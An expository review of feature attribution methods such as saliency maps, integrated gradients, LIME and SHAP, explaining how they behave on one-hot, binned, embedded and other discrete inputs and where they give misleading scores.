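# Saliency Maps, LIME and SHAP on Handcrafted and Discrete Inputs: How They Are Applied and Where They Fail

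## Explaining one prediction after training

Post-hoc feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a trained machine-learning model's prediction for one input. The techniques are post-hoc because they are applied after training and leave the model unchanged. They give each input feature a score that represents how much it contributed to the prediction. The scores are usually shown as a bar chart next to a credit decision, or as a sentence with some words coloured in.

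*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these techniques, writes the model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a single number f(x), such as a probability. An attribution method takes f and x and returns a vector of scores φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d). A positive φᵢ means that feature i raised the output relative to some point of comparison, and a negative φᵢ means that it lowered the output.

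*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose model uses two columns, age and education. Ann, who is 30 and has a bachelor's degree, is denied a loan, while Bob, who is 40 and has the same degree, is approved. We add invented numbers to this example. If the model gives Ann a 0.30 probability of approval and the average applicant gets 0.55, an attribution might assign −0.20 to her age and −0.05 to her degree.

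Those scores are local, meaning they apply only to Ann's application. Global scores describe the model's behaviour over many inputs, and a common way to compute them is to average the absolute values of the local scores. For a credit-risk model with 17 features, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that the top five features held 67.4% of the total when scores were averaged this way over 100 test cases. Such averages are useful to whoever maintains the model, but they can't explain why Ann's application failed, because a feature that hardly matters on average may have decided her case.

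### Handcrafted features and discrete inputs

A handcrafted feature is an input column that people designed from raw data, such as a debt-to-income ratio, an age band or a count of missed payments. A discrete input takes separate values with nothing valid in between. Home ownership is discrete because an applicant rents, owns outright or has a mortgage. A feature can be both handcrafted and discrete, as an age band is.

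Loan tables mix both kinds, but discrete inputs also occur outside tables. A language model receives a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no values between the tokens "good" and "bad". A DNA sequence has one of four letters (A, C, G or T) at each position. In chess, a piece is either on the board or not. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) treats each piece as one feature, identified by its type, colour and square, and splits a chess engine's evaluation of the position among the pieces.

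Models compute with numbers, so a value like "rent" needs an encoding, which is a rule for turning it into numbers. Four encodings come up often in work on attributions.

The simplest way to encode a category is with integers, such as own = 0, rent = 1 and mortgage = 2. These codes imply an order and distances that may be meaningless, since renting is not midway between owning and having a mortgage. For education levels, the order makes sense, but the distances may not.

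One-hot encoding avoids the false order by giving each category its own 0/1 column and setting exactly one of them to 1. Rent becomes (0, 1, 0), and a DNA letter becomes four columns with a single 1. This encoding also adds columns. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses a model trained on UCI Adult, a 1994 US census extract used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One-hot encoding turned the table's 12 readable columns, eight of them categorical, into 106 model inputs.

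Binning makes a continuous column discrete. An analyst may split age into ranges of equal width, or into ranges that hold roughly equal numbers of people, and then give the model a bin number, a set of one-hot columns or one representative age per bin.

Word embeddings are the usual encoding for text. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, often several hundred, which the model learned in training. Tokens with similar uses tend to get similar lists. The numbers are continuous, but each token is a single point in that space, and the points in between don't correspond to any token.

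### Inputs that cannot occur

Almost every attribution method works by changing the input, actually or hypothetically, and observing how the output changes. Small changes to a photograph are fairly harmless, because a photograph with one pixel slightly brightened is still a photograph. But a categorical input can't be changed slightly, because it has no values between, for example, "rent" and "own".

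The model returns a number even for an input that cannot occur. Given (0.5, 0.5, 0) for home ownership, a neural network multiplies and adds as usual, while a decision tree compares 0.5 with its threshold and sends the applicant down one branch. Neither raises an error. Such a row is an unsupported input, meaning that it cannot occur or that nothing like it was in the training data, so no data constrained the model's behaviour there. Sarpong and Commey describe the output at such points as extrapolation.

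These rows arise from ordinary practice. To save computing time, analysts often summarise a dataset by a few averaged rows. Patel avoided this because the average of several integer codes for occupation can be a fraction that matches no category. The one-hot step would then set all the occupation columns to 0, leaving the person in no occupation category, not even "missing". Varying one-hot columns independently can also produce people with two occupations. A row can also be unsupported when each value is plausible on its own, as with a 20-year-old who has 30 years of work experience.

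Invalid inputs are easier to detect in chess, where the rules define a valid position, than in loan models, which rarely have equivalent rules. Removing pieces one after another can leave a position that the engine rejects, such as one where the side to move is already giving checkmate. Spinnato first tries giving the move to the other side and, if the position is still invalid, assigns it a default value of 0.5, the value of a draw. That default enters the average used to compute each piece's score, so part of the explanation may come from the default rather than the engine.

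Photographs have this problem too, since a face half covered by a grey patch is not a natural image. But an image has valid neighbours in every direction, while for tables it is hard even to say what a direction is. For this reason, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) calls tables a challenging setting for methods that move through the input space.

### Three families of methods

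Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input number, so a large derivative means a tiny change in that number would change the output a lot. Plotting the derivatives for each pixel of an image gives a saliency map. Categorical inputs are a problem, and *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which deals with clinical tables, treats gradient attribution as undefined for them.

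Perturbation methods change or remove parts of the input and record how much the output changes, so they only need to be able to run the model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also fits a surrogate, a simple and typically linear model that imitates the original near one input. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the scores.

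Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. When the players are features, a feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The best-known version of this method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

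SHAP is also the method that most people who work with tabular data will encounter. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes it as often the first technique practitioners try, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names LIME and SHAP as the two methods mostly studied in credit scoring research. The best figures on actual use come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms already using AI had some explainability method in place, and 64% used SHAP. The most common type of model, with 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which despite its name usually combines decision trees. A tree's output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods give no useful information.

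People use the scores for different purposes. In medicine, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) uses KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, to split a patient's predicted risk among clinical features. Hwang and colleagues list some uses with more legal weight: a rejected applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, an auditor may want to know whether age or race drove it, and a company may need explanations to show under the European Union's AI Act or data protection law.

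### The choices behind a score

The software produces scores with very little input from the user, so it is easy to overlook the decisions behind them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Four decisions on it matter for every method that runs the model on altered inputs, and a user who leaves them to the library is choosing its defaults.

One choice is which output to explain. A chess engine reports its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and assigns arbitrary, huge values to forced mates. Spinnato therefore converts the evaluation s into a probability that White wins, 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368·s)). On that scale, going from level to one pawn ahead raises the probability from 0.50 to about 0.59, while going from nine pawns ahead to ten raises it by only about 0.01, although both changes are 100 centipawns. With a classifier, one can likewise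 explain either the probability or the raw score from which the model computes it.

An explanation also depends on what counts as one feature. One-hot encoding turns a yes/no question about smoking into two columns, and Hwang and colleagues note that an explanation may then credit a low cancer risk both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0, which gives one fact two scores. Occupation in the census table would get 15 scores. Patel kept the encoding inside the model and explained the 12 readable columns, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does the same. Patel also dropped a column that repeated education as an integer, because keeping it would have split the same information between two scores.

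Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the method also needs a value to put in its place. One source is a baseline, a single reference input. For text, the baseline may be an empty or masked sentence, as *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. For chess, Spinnato uses a board with only the two kings. The alternative is background data, a set of reference rows from which the method draws replacement values. Patel used 40 real rows from the training set.

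The choice of baseline can change the attributions, as in Sarpong and Commey's example of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). If x₁ means "rents" and x₂ means "has missed a payment", the model adds risk only when both are true. Against the baseline (0, 0), someone who neither rents nor has missed a payment, each feature gets ½. Against (1, 0), a renter who hasn't missed a payment, renting gets 0 and the missed payment gets 1. Both results are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people, and readers can't tell which comparison a chart shows unless it states the baseline.

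The last decision is how many samples to draw. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, which means 4,096 subsets for 12 features and about a billion for the 30 pieces other than kings at the start of a chess game, so software uses a sample instead. Spinnato stops at 10,000 altered boards per position, with at most a tenth of a second of engine time for each, or up to about 17 minutes in total. Patel used 1,500 subsets for each KernelSHAP explanation, averaging each subset over the 40 background rows, and 5,000 altered inputs for each LIME explanation. Because the samples are random, running the same explanation twice gives somewhat different scores.

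Patel found that the LIME library by default divides every continuous column into quartiles before fitting its surrogate model. A user who enters age as a number therefore gets back a score for an age range.

### Completeness and faithfulness

Scores satisfy completeness if they add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction: φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. With background data, the average prediction over the background rows replaces f(x′). Ann's invented scores satisfy completeness, since −0.20 − 0.05 = 0.30 − 0.55. Shapley values satisfy it by construction, but plain gradients generally don't, and LIME doesn't guarantee it.

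Completeness only guarantees that the scores add up to the right total. Assigning the whole −0.25 to Ann's degree and nothing to her age would also be complete, even if the model barely used the degree. Readers of the chart care about faithfulness, meaning how well the scores reflect what the model computes. A sensible-looking chart is no evidence of faithfulness, since a loan officer may find it convincing because it lists the reasons a loan officer would have had.

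Faithfulness is also much harder to check than completeness. Checking completeness takes one addition, but most models have no true list of scores to compare an explanation with, as Sarpong and Commey stress, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. A common test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls, but on a table of categories, removing features can itself create unsupported inputs.

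## Gradient methods on one-hot and embedded inputs

Gradient methods take little extra work because the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. But a gradient describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the input, and a tiny change to a category or a word does not produce another valid one.

### From slopes to scores

The simplest score for input i is the gradient, Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x. The software runs the model once, then applies the chain rule backward from the output to compute every derivative in a single pass. A saliency map usually plots the absolute values of these derivatives.

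Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains that people debug a linear model by looking at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value, and that the gradient is the closest thing a neural network has to a coefficient. In a block of one-hot columns, the product is zero for every category the applicant doesn't belong to, so only the column for the applicant's own category can get a nonzero score.

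SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the input n times and averages the gradients, (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ), which evens out sharp local fluctuations. The noise changes home ownership coded as (0, 1, 0) to something like (0.08, 0.93, −0.11), which doesn't correspond to any category.

Integrated gradients (IG) is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, and it addresses a failure of the plain gradient. Their example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output there is 1 higher than at x = 0. IG therefore collects slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input:

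IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The software computes integrated gradients by taking the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x, averaging the gradients, and multiplying each feature's average by the change in that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calls. In the one-input example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is ½, and ½ times 2 gives the full change of 1. The scores satisfy completeness because integrating the gradient along the path gives the total change in the output. If the sum of the computed scores is far from that change, the user needs more points.

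Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a handcrafted feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly zero, however the model uses it. The all-zero baseline is a common default, but Sarpong and Commey call it often pathological because it conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". In a loan table, an applicant with no missed payments would get a score of zero for that feature, even if the clean record affected the model's prediction. With a baseline of column averages, income would instead score zero for applicants with an average income. For one-hot columns, the average is a set of frequencies such as (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which no applicant has.

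None of the four methods applies directly to decision trees, because their slopes are zero almost everywhere. Integrating along a path doesn't solve this for IG, because completeness requires a continuous function and a tree's output jumps. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so IG assigns 0 to a feature that changed the output by 1. A gradient-boosted model is a sum of such trees and has the same defect. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) mentions a 2019 extension of IG to certain discontinuous functions used in finance, but the standard formula needs a neural network or some other smooth model.

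### Two models that agree on every applicant

The earlier product model computes the risk score ab, where a is 1 if the applicant rents and b is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and each is 0 otherwise. A second model computes a²b³. Both models give 1 to renters who have missed a payment and 0 to the other three kinds of applicant, so no dataset could distinguish them.

The functions ab and a²b³ have different derivatives. At the input (1, 1), the derivatives of ab are b and a, which both equal 1. The derivatives of a²b³ are 2ab³ and 3a²b², which equal 2 and 3. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the derivatives along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, which consists of the points (t, t) for t from 0 to 1. On this line, both derivatives of ab equal t, and each averages ½. The derivatives of a²b³ equal 2t⁴ and 3t⁴, which average 2/5 and 3/5.

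| Model | Gradient at (1, 1) | IG from (0, 0) | Sum of IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| a²b³ | (2, 3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 |

An analyst with the second model would report that the missed payment counted 1.5 times as much as renting, while an analyst with the first would report that they counted equally. The disagreement comes entirely from values of a and b that no applicant can have. SmoothGrad doesn't remove it, because with noise of standard deviation 0.1 the expected scores are (2.06, 3.06) for a²b³ and still (1, 1) for ab. Both pairs of IG scores add up correctly, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the disagreement either.

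The two risk models can receive different IG scores even though IG satisfies an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Implementation Invariance, which requires two networks to receive the same scores if their outputs are equal for all inputs. The axiom considers all real-valued inputs, including a = 0.5, where the two models differ. It therefore doesn't guarantee equal scores for models that agree only on 0/1 inputs, even if the data contains no other values.

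*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows the same effect with continuous values. In its data, the second value in a series is always a fixed multiple of the first, x₂ = δx₁. One model computes βx₂, and another adds γ(x₂ − δx₁) to this, which is zero on every row of data. The extra term raised the score of x₁ from 0 to 0.25 under saliency and SmoothGrad, and from 0 to 0.20 under IG. Analysts create such fixed relations whenever they compute one column from others.

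These scores might be useful to an engineer who is curious about how a network extrapolates, since a²b³ and ab are different functions. But they don't help a rejected applicant who wants to understand a decision, because the two models make the same decision for every real person.

The gradient can also be zero for a feature that clearly matters. Suppose a model flags an applicant who rents or has missed a payment, and computes this logical OR as min(a + b, 1). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so small changes have no effect and the gradient is (0, 0). These zeros are defensible in that removing either condition alone would leave the flag in place, but they don't explain why the applicant was flagged. IG from (0, 0) assigns 0.5 to each feature, because both slopes are 1 until halfway along the path (t = ½) and 0 afterwards. However, the nonzero slopes all come from points such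 as (0.3, 0.3), which can't describe a real applicant because both features are binary.

### The one-hot problem and its correction

Gradients on one-hot columns can include an arbitrary constant, a problem that can be partly corrected. In every valid row, the columns that encode one feature add up to 1. Suppose training leaves the network with an extra term, c · (sum of these columns − 1). The term is zero for every valid row, so it changes no prediction and can't be detected with test data, but it adds c to the gradient with respect to each of these columns.

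Suppose the gradient for own, rent and mortgage is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and the applicant rents. Gradient times input gives renting a score of −0.3. With c = 1, the gradient becomes (1.5, 0.7, 1.1) and the score changes sign to +0.7, although the model's prediction is the same for every applicant.

The effect on IG depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a real applicant who owns a home, (1, 0, 0), the extra term raises the score of the rent column by c and lowers the score of the own column by c, so the total for home ownership does not change. With the all-zero baseline, which does not represent any real applicant, the score for renting rises by c.

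Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, derived a correction for DNA models. The four one-hot columns at each position satisfy x + y + z + w = 1, which describes a flat surface in four-dimensional space. All data lie on that surface, so training constrains the model along it but not away from it. The direction that points straight off the surface is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). The part of the gradient G in that direction is (G·n)n, and each of its four entries works out to the mean μ of the four gradient entries. Subtracting it leaves

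G_corrected = G − (G·n)n, or entry by entry, Gₐ − μ

The correction therefore subtracts the mean over the categories at each position. It takes one line of code and works for any number of categories. In the loan example, (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.7, 1.1) both become (0.4, −0.4, 0).

To test how much this matters in practice, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them, which are short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, while negative sequences drew on a larger pool. Because the researchers had planted the motifs, they knew which letters should score highly. They trained four convolutional networks, each 50 times from different random starting weights, and compared the scores with the planted motifs before and after the correction. They also trained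 networks on ten real datasets of where proteins bind to DNA in a human cell line.

The correction consistently brought saliency map, SmoothGrad and IG scores closer to the planted motifs. The researchers also measured the angle between each gradient and the surface on which the data lie. At 30 degrees, the part of the gradient that the data do not constrain is half as long as the whole gradient. It is as long as the constrained part at 45 degrees and about 1.7 times as long at 60 degrees. In each map, about 20–40% of positions exceeded 30 degrees, 10–20% exceeded 45 degrees and 5–15% exceeded 60 degrees, with similar figures for the real data. Larger random starting weights made the angles larger, which suggests that the unconstrained part is partly left over from before training.

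Planted motifs are good but imperfect evidence, since a network may reach the right answer through only some of them. Individual maps also sometimes improved only slightly, because many of the large angles occurred at positions with low scores. Still, Majdandzic and colleagues rarely saw a map get worse, and they recommend always applying the correction. They tested it only on DNA, but the derivation applies equally to a loan table, with one mean for each categorical feature.

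The correction can't fix errors in the gradient along the surface. Suppose the two risk models had coded renting as two columns, yes and no. The corrected gradients for renting would be (½, −½) for ab and (1, −1) for a²b³, so they would still differ.

Correcting the gradient also doesn't help with categories that are missing from the data. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) examines a release of 30,483 RNA sequences, each nine letters long, in which the fourth letter is always G. A model could contain the term θ·x_A at that position, where x_A is the column for the letter A. The term is zero for every sequence in the data, so θ could be any number. The corrected gradient is θ(¾, −¼, −¼, −¼), which is just as arbitrary as θ. A loan model has the same problem with any occupation missing from its training table.

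Researchers can avoid gradients by swapping one valid letter for another and rerunning the model. Majdandzic and colleagues note that this approach doesn't need the correction.

### From vectors to word scores

The gradient can be taken with respect to the numbers that encode a category, provided the model accepts values between those numbers. Majdandzic and colleagues routinely compute this gradient. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* calls gradients undefined for categorical inputs, in the sense that there is no derivative with respect to the category itself.

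A model with an embedding table can't look up fractional inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) studies a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. At each variant, a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of the less common DNA letter, and the model has a learned vector for each count. There is no vector for 0.5 copies, so integrated gradients (IG) has to run on the vectors instead of the counts, as it does for text.

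A gradient method then returns one number per vector dimension, and these must be combined into one score per token. A common method, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry and adds the products. Another takes the length of the gradient vector. The two scores can differ sharply. If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.5, 1), the products cancel and the token scores 0, but the length of the gradient is about 1.12. A length is never negative, so it can't distinguish tokens that raised the output from tokens that lowered it. For IG, Sanyal and Ren add the scores of all dimensions, which keeps the sign and preserves completeness.

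Tokenisers also split words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) explains a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The model's tokeniser splits "unmotivated" into three pieces, and the researchers add their scores together. Before displaying the results, they also set a word's score to zero if its sign is opposite to that of the overall rating, and they hide words with below-average scores. This makes the coloured sentence easier to read, but readers can no longer see that a word like "lazy" pulled the rating down.

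### What counts as no word

IG on text needs a baseline vector for each token. The usual choices are a vector of zeros, the average embedding, the embedding of the padding token (PAD) that fills short texts up to a fixed length, and the embedding of the mask token (MASK) that replaces hidden words during the training of models such as BERT.

MASK has the best argument in its favour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it because the model often saw words replaced with MASK in training and so learned to treat it as missing information. Autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time and include most current chatbots, have no such token, and they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

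Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, prefer MASK to PAD as a baseline for a different reason, which is that it can bring the model's output closer to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a near-zero baseline output so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. For texts of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with MASK and 1.12 with PAD, but for a single token it was about 1.4 with either.

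Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite. They ran IG with all four baselines on tweets, film reviews and personal accounts of verbal aggression, then removed the highest-scoring words and measured the change in output. MASK consistently did worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal. They chose zeros, partly because zeros gave the lowest baseline output at almost every text length. MASK was the most numerically accurate, with the smallest gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference in output between the text and the baseline.

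Their model is built on RoBERTa, which also learned from masked text, so MASK should have been a suitable baseline. Perhaps training on the agency task weakened what the model had learned about MASK, or perhaps the removal test favours baselines that resemble the way it removes words. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A low baseline output makes the sum of the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish that the model treats the baseline as an absence of words.

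### Paths that stay close to real words

Whatever the baseline, a straight path runs through empty space. In Sanyal and Ren's example sentence, "the movie was good!", IG moves the embedding of "good" in a straight line to that of PAD. The points on the way are unsupported inputs that can lie far from every word in the vocabulary. Their alternative, Discretized IG (DIG), bends the path so that it passes near real words. For each word it proceeds as follows:

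1. Start at the word's embedding and list its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3, and the "max-count" version picks the one that needs adjustment in the fewest dimensions.
3. Adjust the anchor so that every dimension lies between the word and the baseline. Dimensions that already do so stay as they are, and the others move to a point slightly closer to the baseline than the current word.
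4. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, take the anchor as the new current word, and repeat until the path has the chosen number of points.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the step to the next point, and add up the results over all points and dimensions.

The adjustment in step 3 keeps the path from doubling back, but it also moves the points off the real words again. On average, they are still closer to real words than IG's points are.

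Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three language models and three sets of film reviews, and report better results than earlier gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. Their tables support this for log-odds, which measures how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top 20% of words are blanked out. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB reviews. For the small model DistilBERT on one dataset, log-odds was −0.950 with IG and −1.259 with DIG, where lower is better. On sufficiency, which measures how well the top words alone preserve the prediction, a SHAP-like gradient method beat DIG for BERT on two of the three datasets.

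The evidence that closeness to real words caused the improvement is weaker. The correlation between closeness and log-odds averaged only 0.32 over the nine combinations and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, random anchors had a log-odds score of −0.834, compared with −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of DIG. Random anchors therefore achieved about nine-tenths of DIG's gain over IG without any search for a suitable neighbour.

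The measurements are a bigger weakness. Of the three measures, log-odds replaces words with padding and comprehensiveness deletes them. A review with a fifth of its words blanked out falls in the kind of unsupported region that DIG was designed to avoid. DIG also uses PAD as its baseline, so a test that inserts padding may favour scores computed relative to PAD. Sanyal and Ren asked people to rank explanations for 50 sentences from each of two datasets, and they preferred DIG's, but this preference doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model.

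Sinha Roy and Kundu's method, Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG), keeps the path close to the straight line. It places evenly spaced points on the line, then finds a suitable real word near each point and adjusts it as DIG does. On DistilBERT, UDIG's log-odds were −1.653, compared with −1.229 for DIG and −0.950 for IG (lower is better). But UDIG also replaced the PAD baseline with MASK, so the effect of the new path can't be separated from that of the new baseline. Plain IG did slightly better on sufficiency for one of the three review datasets. On passage-based question answering, plain IG beat DIG on every measure, and UDIG beat both.

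Bent paths also make the scores less accurate. DIG and UDIG satisfy completeness in theory, but the gradients along a long, crooked path are hard to sum precisely. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that DIG's scores typically missed the correct total by 30% to 110%, depending on the model and task, and UDIG's by 15% to 31%. Sanyal and Ren had reported an error of about 5% for DIG on one of the same model-task combinations. Adding points reduces the error in plain IG, but in DIG it lengthens the path and increases the error, so users have to insert midpoints between the existing points instead. UDIG is also slower than IG and DIG. Aghababaei and colleagues left DIG out of their comparison because of the computation it requires and because it had brought no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

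Niwarthana and colleagues also object that DIG chooses an anchor for each word separately. Every word on the path may be close to a real one even though nobody would write the sentence they form. Similarly, each variant in a genotype can have a valid value even though no person carries the combination. Their method instead builds a path through the complete genotypes of people in the training data. It links each person to the most similar others and takes the shortest route from a healthy person to the patient. The stretches between people still contain invalid points but are shorter.

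On the Parkinson's model, the slopes along the straight path were on average 2.5 times as large as those along the path through real people, and their variance from step to step was almost ten times as large. The two paths shared only 38 of their top 100 variants. In synthetic data with known effects, the new path recovered the effects better than IG when the variants interacted (0.57 against 0.31, where 1 is perfect), and about as well as IG when the effects added up (0.62 against 0.61). The choice of path therefore matters mostly when features interact. The new path did not make up for scarce data, since recovery of interacting effects fell to 0.19 for the new path and 0.11 for IG with only 200 people in the training data, roughly the number in the real study.

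### Large language models

Most recent work on token attribution concerns autoregressive models, and its findings differ on which gradient method is best. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's behaviour, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) mostly found the opposite. It tested six models with one to four billion parameters on translation and on predicting the last word of a passage, replacing the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors and measuring the change in the log-probability of the correct token. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on last-word prediction, the change was −1.12 for gradient times input and −0.69 for IG, against −0.23 for a random ranking. IG gave the worse ranking of the two on this test, even though it takes many gradient calls and gradient times input takes only one. For Gemma-3 4B on translation,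 however, IG came first.

Liu and colleagues propose scores that are lengths of gradient vectors. Two of the three versions take the gradient of a quantity that describes the whole distribution over possible next words, rather than of one word's score. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, one of these versions significantly beat the best older method, though often by a small margin, such as −1.17 against −1.12 in the LLaMA example. The versions that use the whole distribution suit open-ended text, where there is no single correct next word to explain.

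Papers in this area tend to rank their own new method first. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its technique with the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG on Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that only its technique stayed faithful under both kinds of test it used. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives one reason to be cautious about such rankings. Some tests alter the input in proportion to the scores, so a method whose scores happen to leave more of the text intact can look more faithful even if it ranks the tokens no better.

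That caution applies to the largest claimed improvement. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that slopes miss too much in autoregressive models and combine three other quantities. For token i and the predicted token T, the score is

Attr(i → T) = M(i) · (β·S(i) + γ·I(i))

M(i) is the token's share of the information that flows to T through the model's attention layers, and the shares sum to 1. S(i) estimates curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change around the token's embedding. I(i) measures how much masking the token changes the predicted distribution. The researchers set both weights, β and γ, to 0.5.

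The researchers compared HETA with nine other methods on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With GPT-J on one benchmark, HETA scored 10.3 on a softened version of comprehensiveness and IG scored 1.87. With Llama-3.1 70B, the scores were 9.9 and 0.13. The researchers also built 2,000 test paragraphs, each joining an irrelevant story to a passage that contains the answer to a question. Their metric adds up the normalised scores on the relevant part and subtracts those on the irrelevant part. HETA reached 4.25 to 5.10, while IG was slightly negative. But the paper defines the scores in a paragraph as summing to 1, so the metric can't exceed 1. The scores or the metric must have been calculated differently from how the paper describes, so the size of HETA's lead on this test has no clear meaning.

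HETA needs more time and memory than gradient methods, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it computed curvature only in the last six layers. Its scores are never negative and don't satisfy completeness. Curvature also doesn't help in every flat region. In the logical OR from earlier, min(a + b, 1) at (1, 1), the slope and curvature are both zero. Masking one feature changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1, so a HETA-style score would be zero for both features. The same can happen when a text states a fact twice and either sentence is enough for the model to answer correctly.

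## Deleting, replacing and LIME

Perturbation methods rerun the model on altered inputs instead of taking derivatives, so they also work on decision trees. They can also avoid fractional inputs if the analyst replaces each value with another valid one.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest way to score a feature is to remove it alone and measure how much the output falls, f(x) − f(x without i). To remove a word from text, the software deletes it or replaces it with a mask token. To remove a feature from a table, it usually replaces the value with zero or the column's average. Deleting "good" from "a good film" leaves an ordinary phrase, but no real applicant has zeros in all the home-ownership columns.

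Valid substitution instead tries every other value that the feature could take. Genomics researchers call this in silico mutagenesis: at each position in a DNA sequence, they swap in each of the three other letters and rerun the model. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* scores each position by the largest of the three falls in output, while *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* averages the three changes. If two substitutions lower the output by 0.6 and 0.1 and the third raises it by 0.1, the largest fall is 0.6 but the average fall is 0.2.

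Scores from valid substitution depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that the encoding allows. The two risk models ab and a²b³, which got different gradient scores, get the same substitution scores because changing either feature at (1, 1) lowers both outputs by 1. The arbitrary constant in one-hot gradients has no effect, because every altered row still has exactly one 1 per categorical feature. But a valid value can produce an unsupported row. The training data may contain no example of that letter at that position, or an applicant switched from "mortgage" to "rent" may still have monthly mortgage payments in another column.

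Substitution takes more computation than a gradient, which needs one backward pass. A sequence of 145 letters needs 435 extra model runs. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* scanned 1,000 sequences of 156 letters, which took 468,000 altered inputs. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* treats substitution as the gold standard but explores gradients as an approximation that takes less computation. Loan tables are much smaller, and scoring the 15 occupations in the census table takes 14 extra runs per person.

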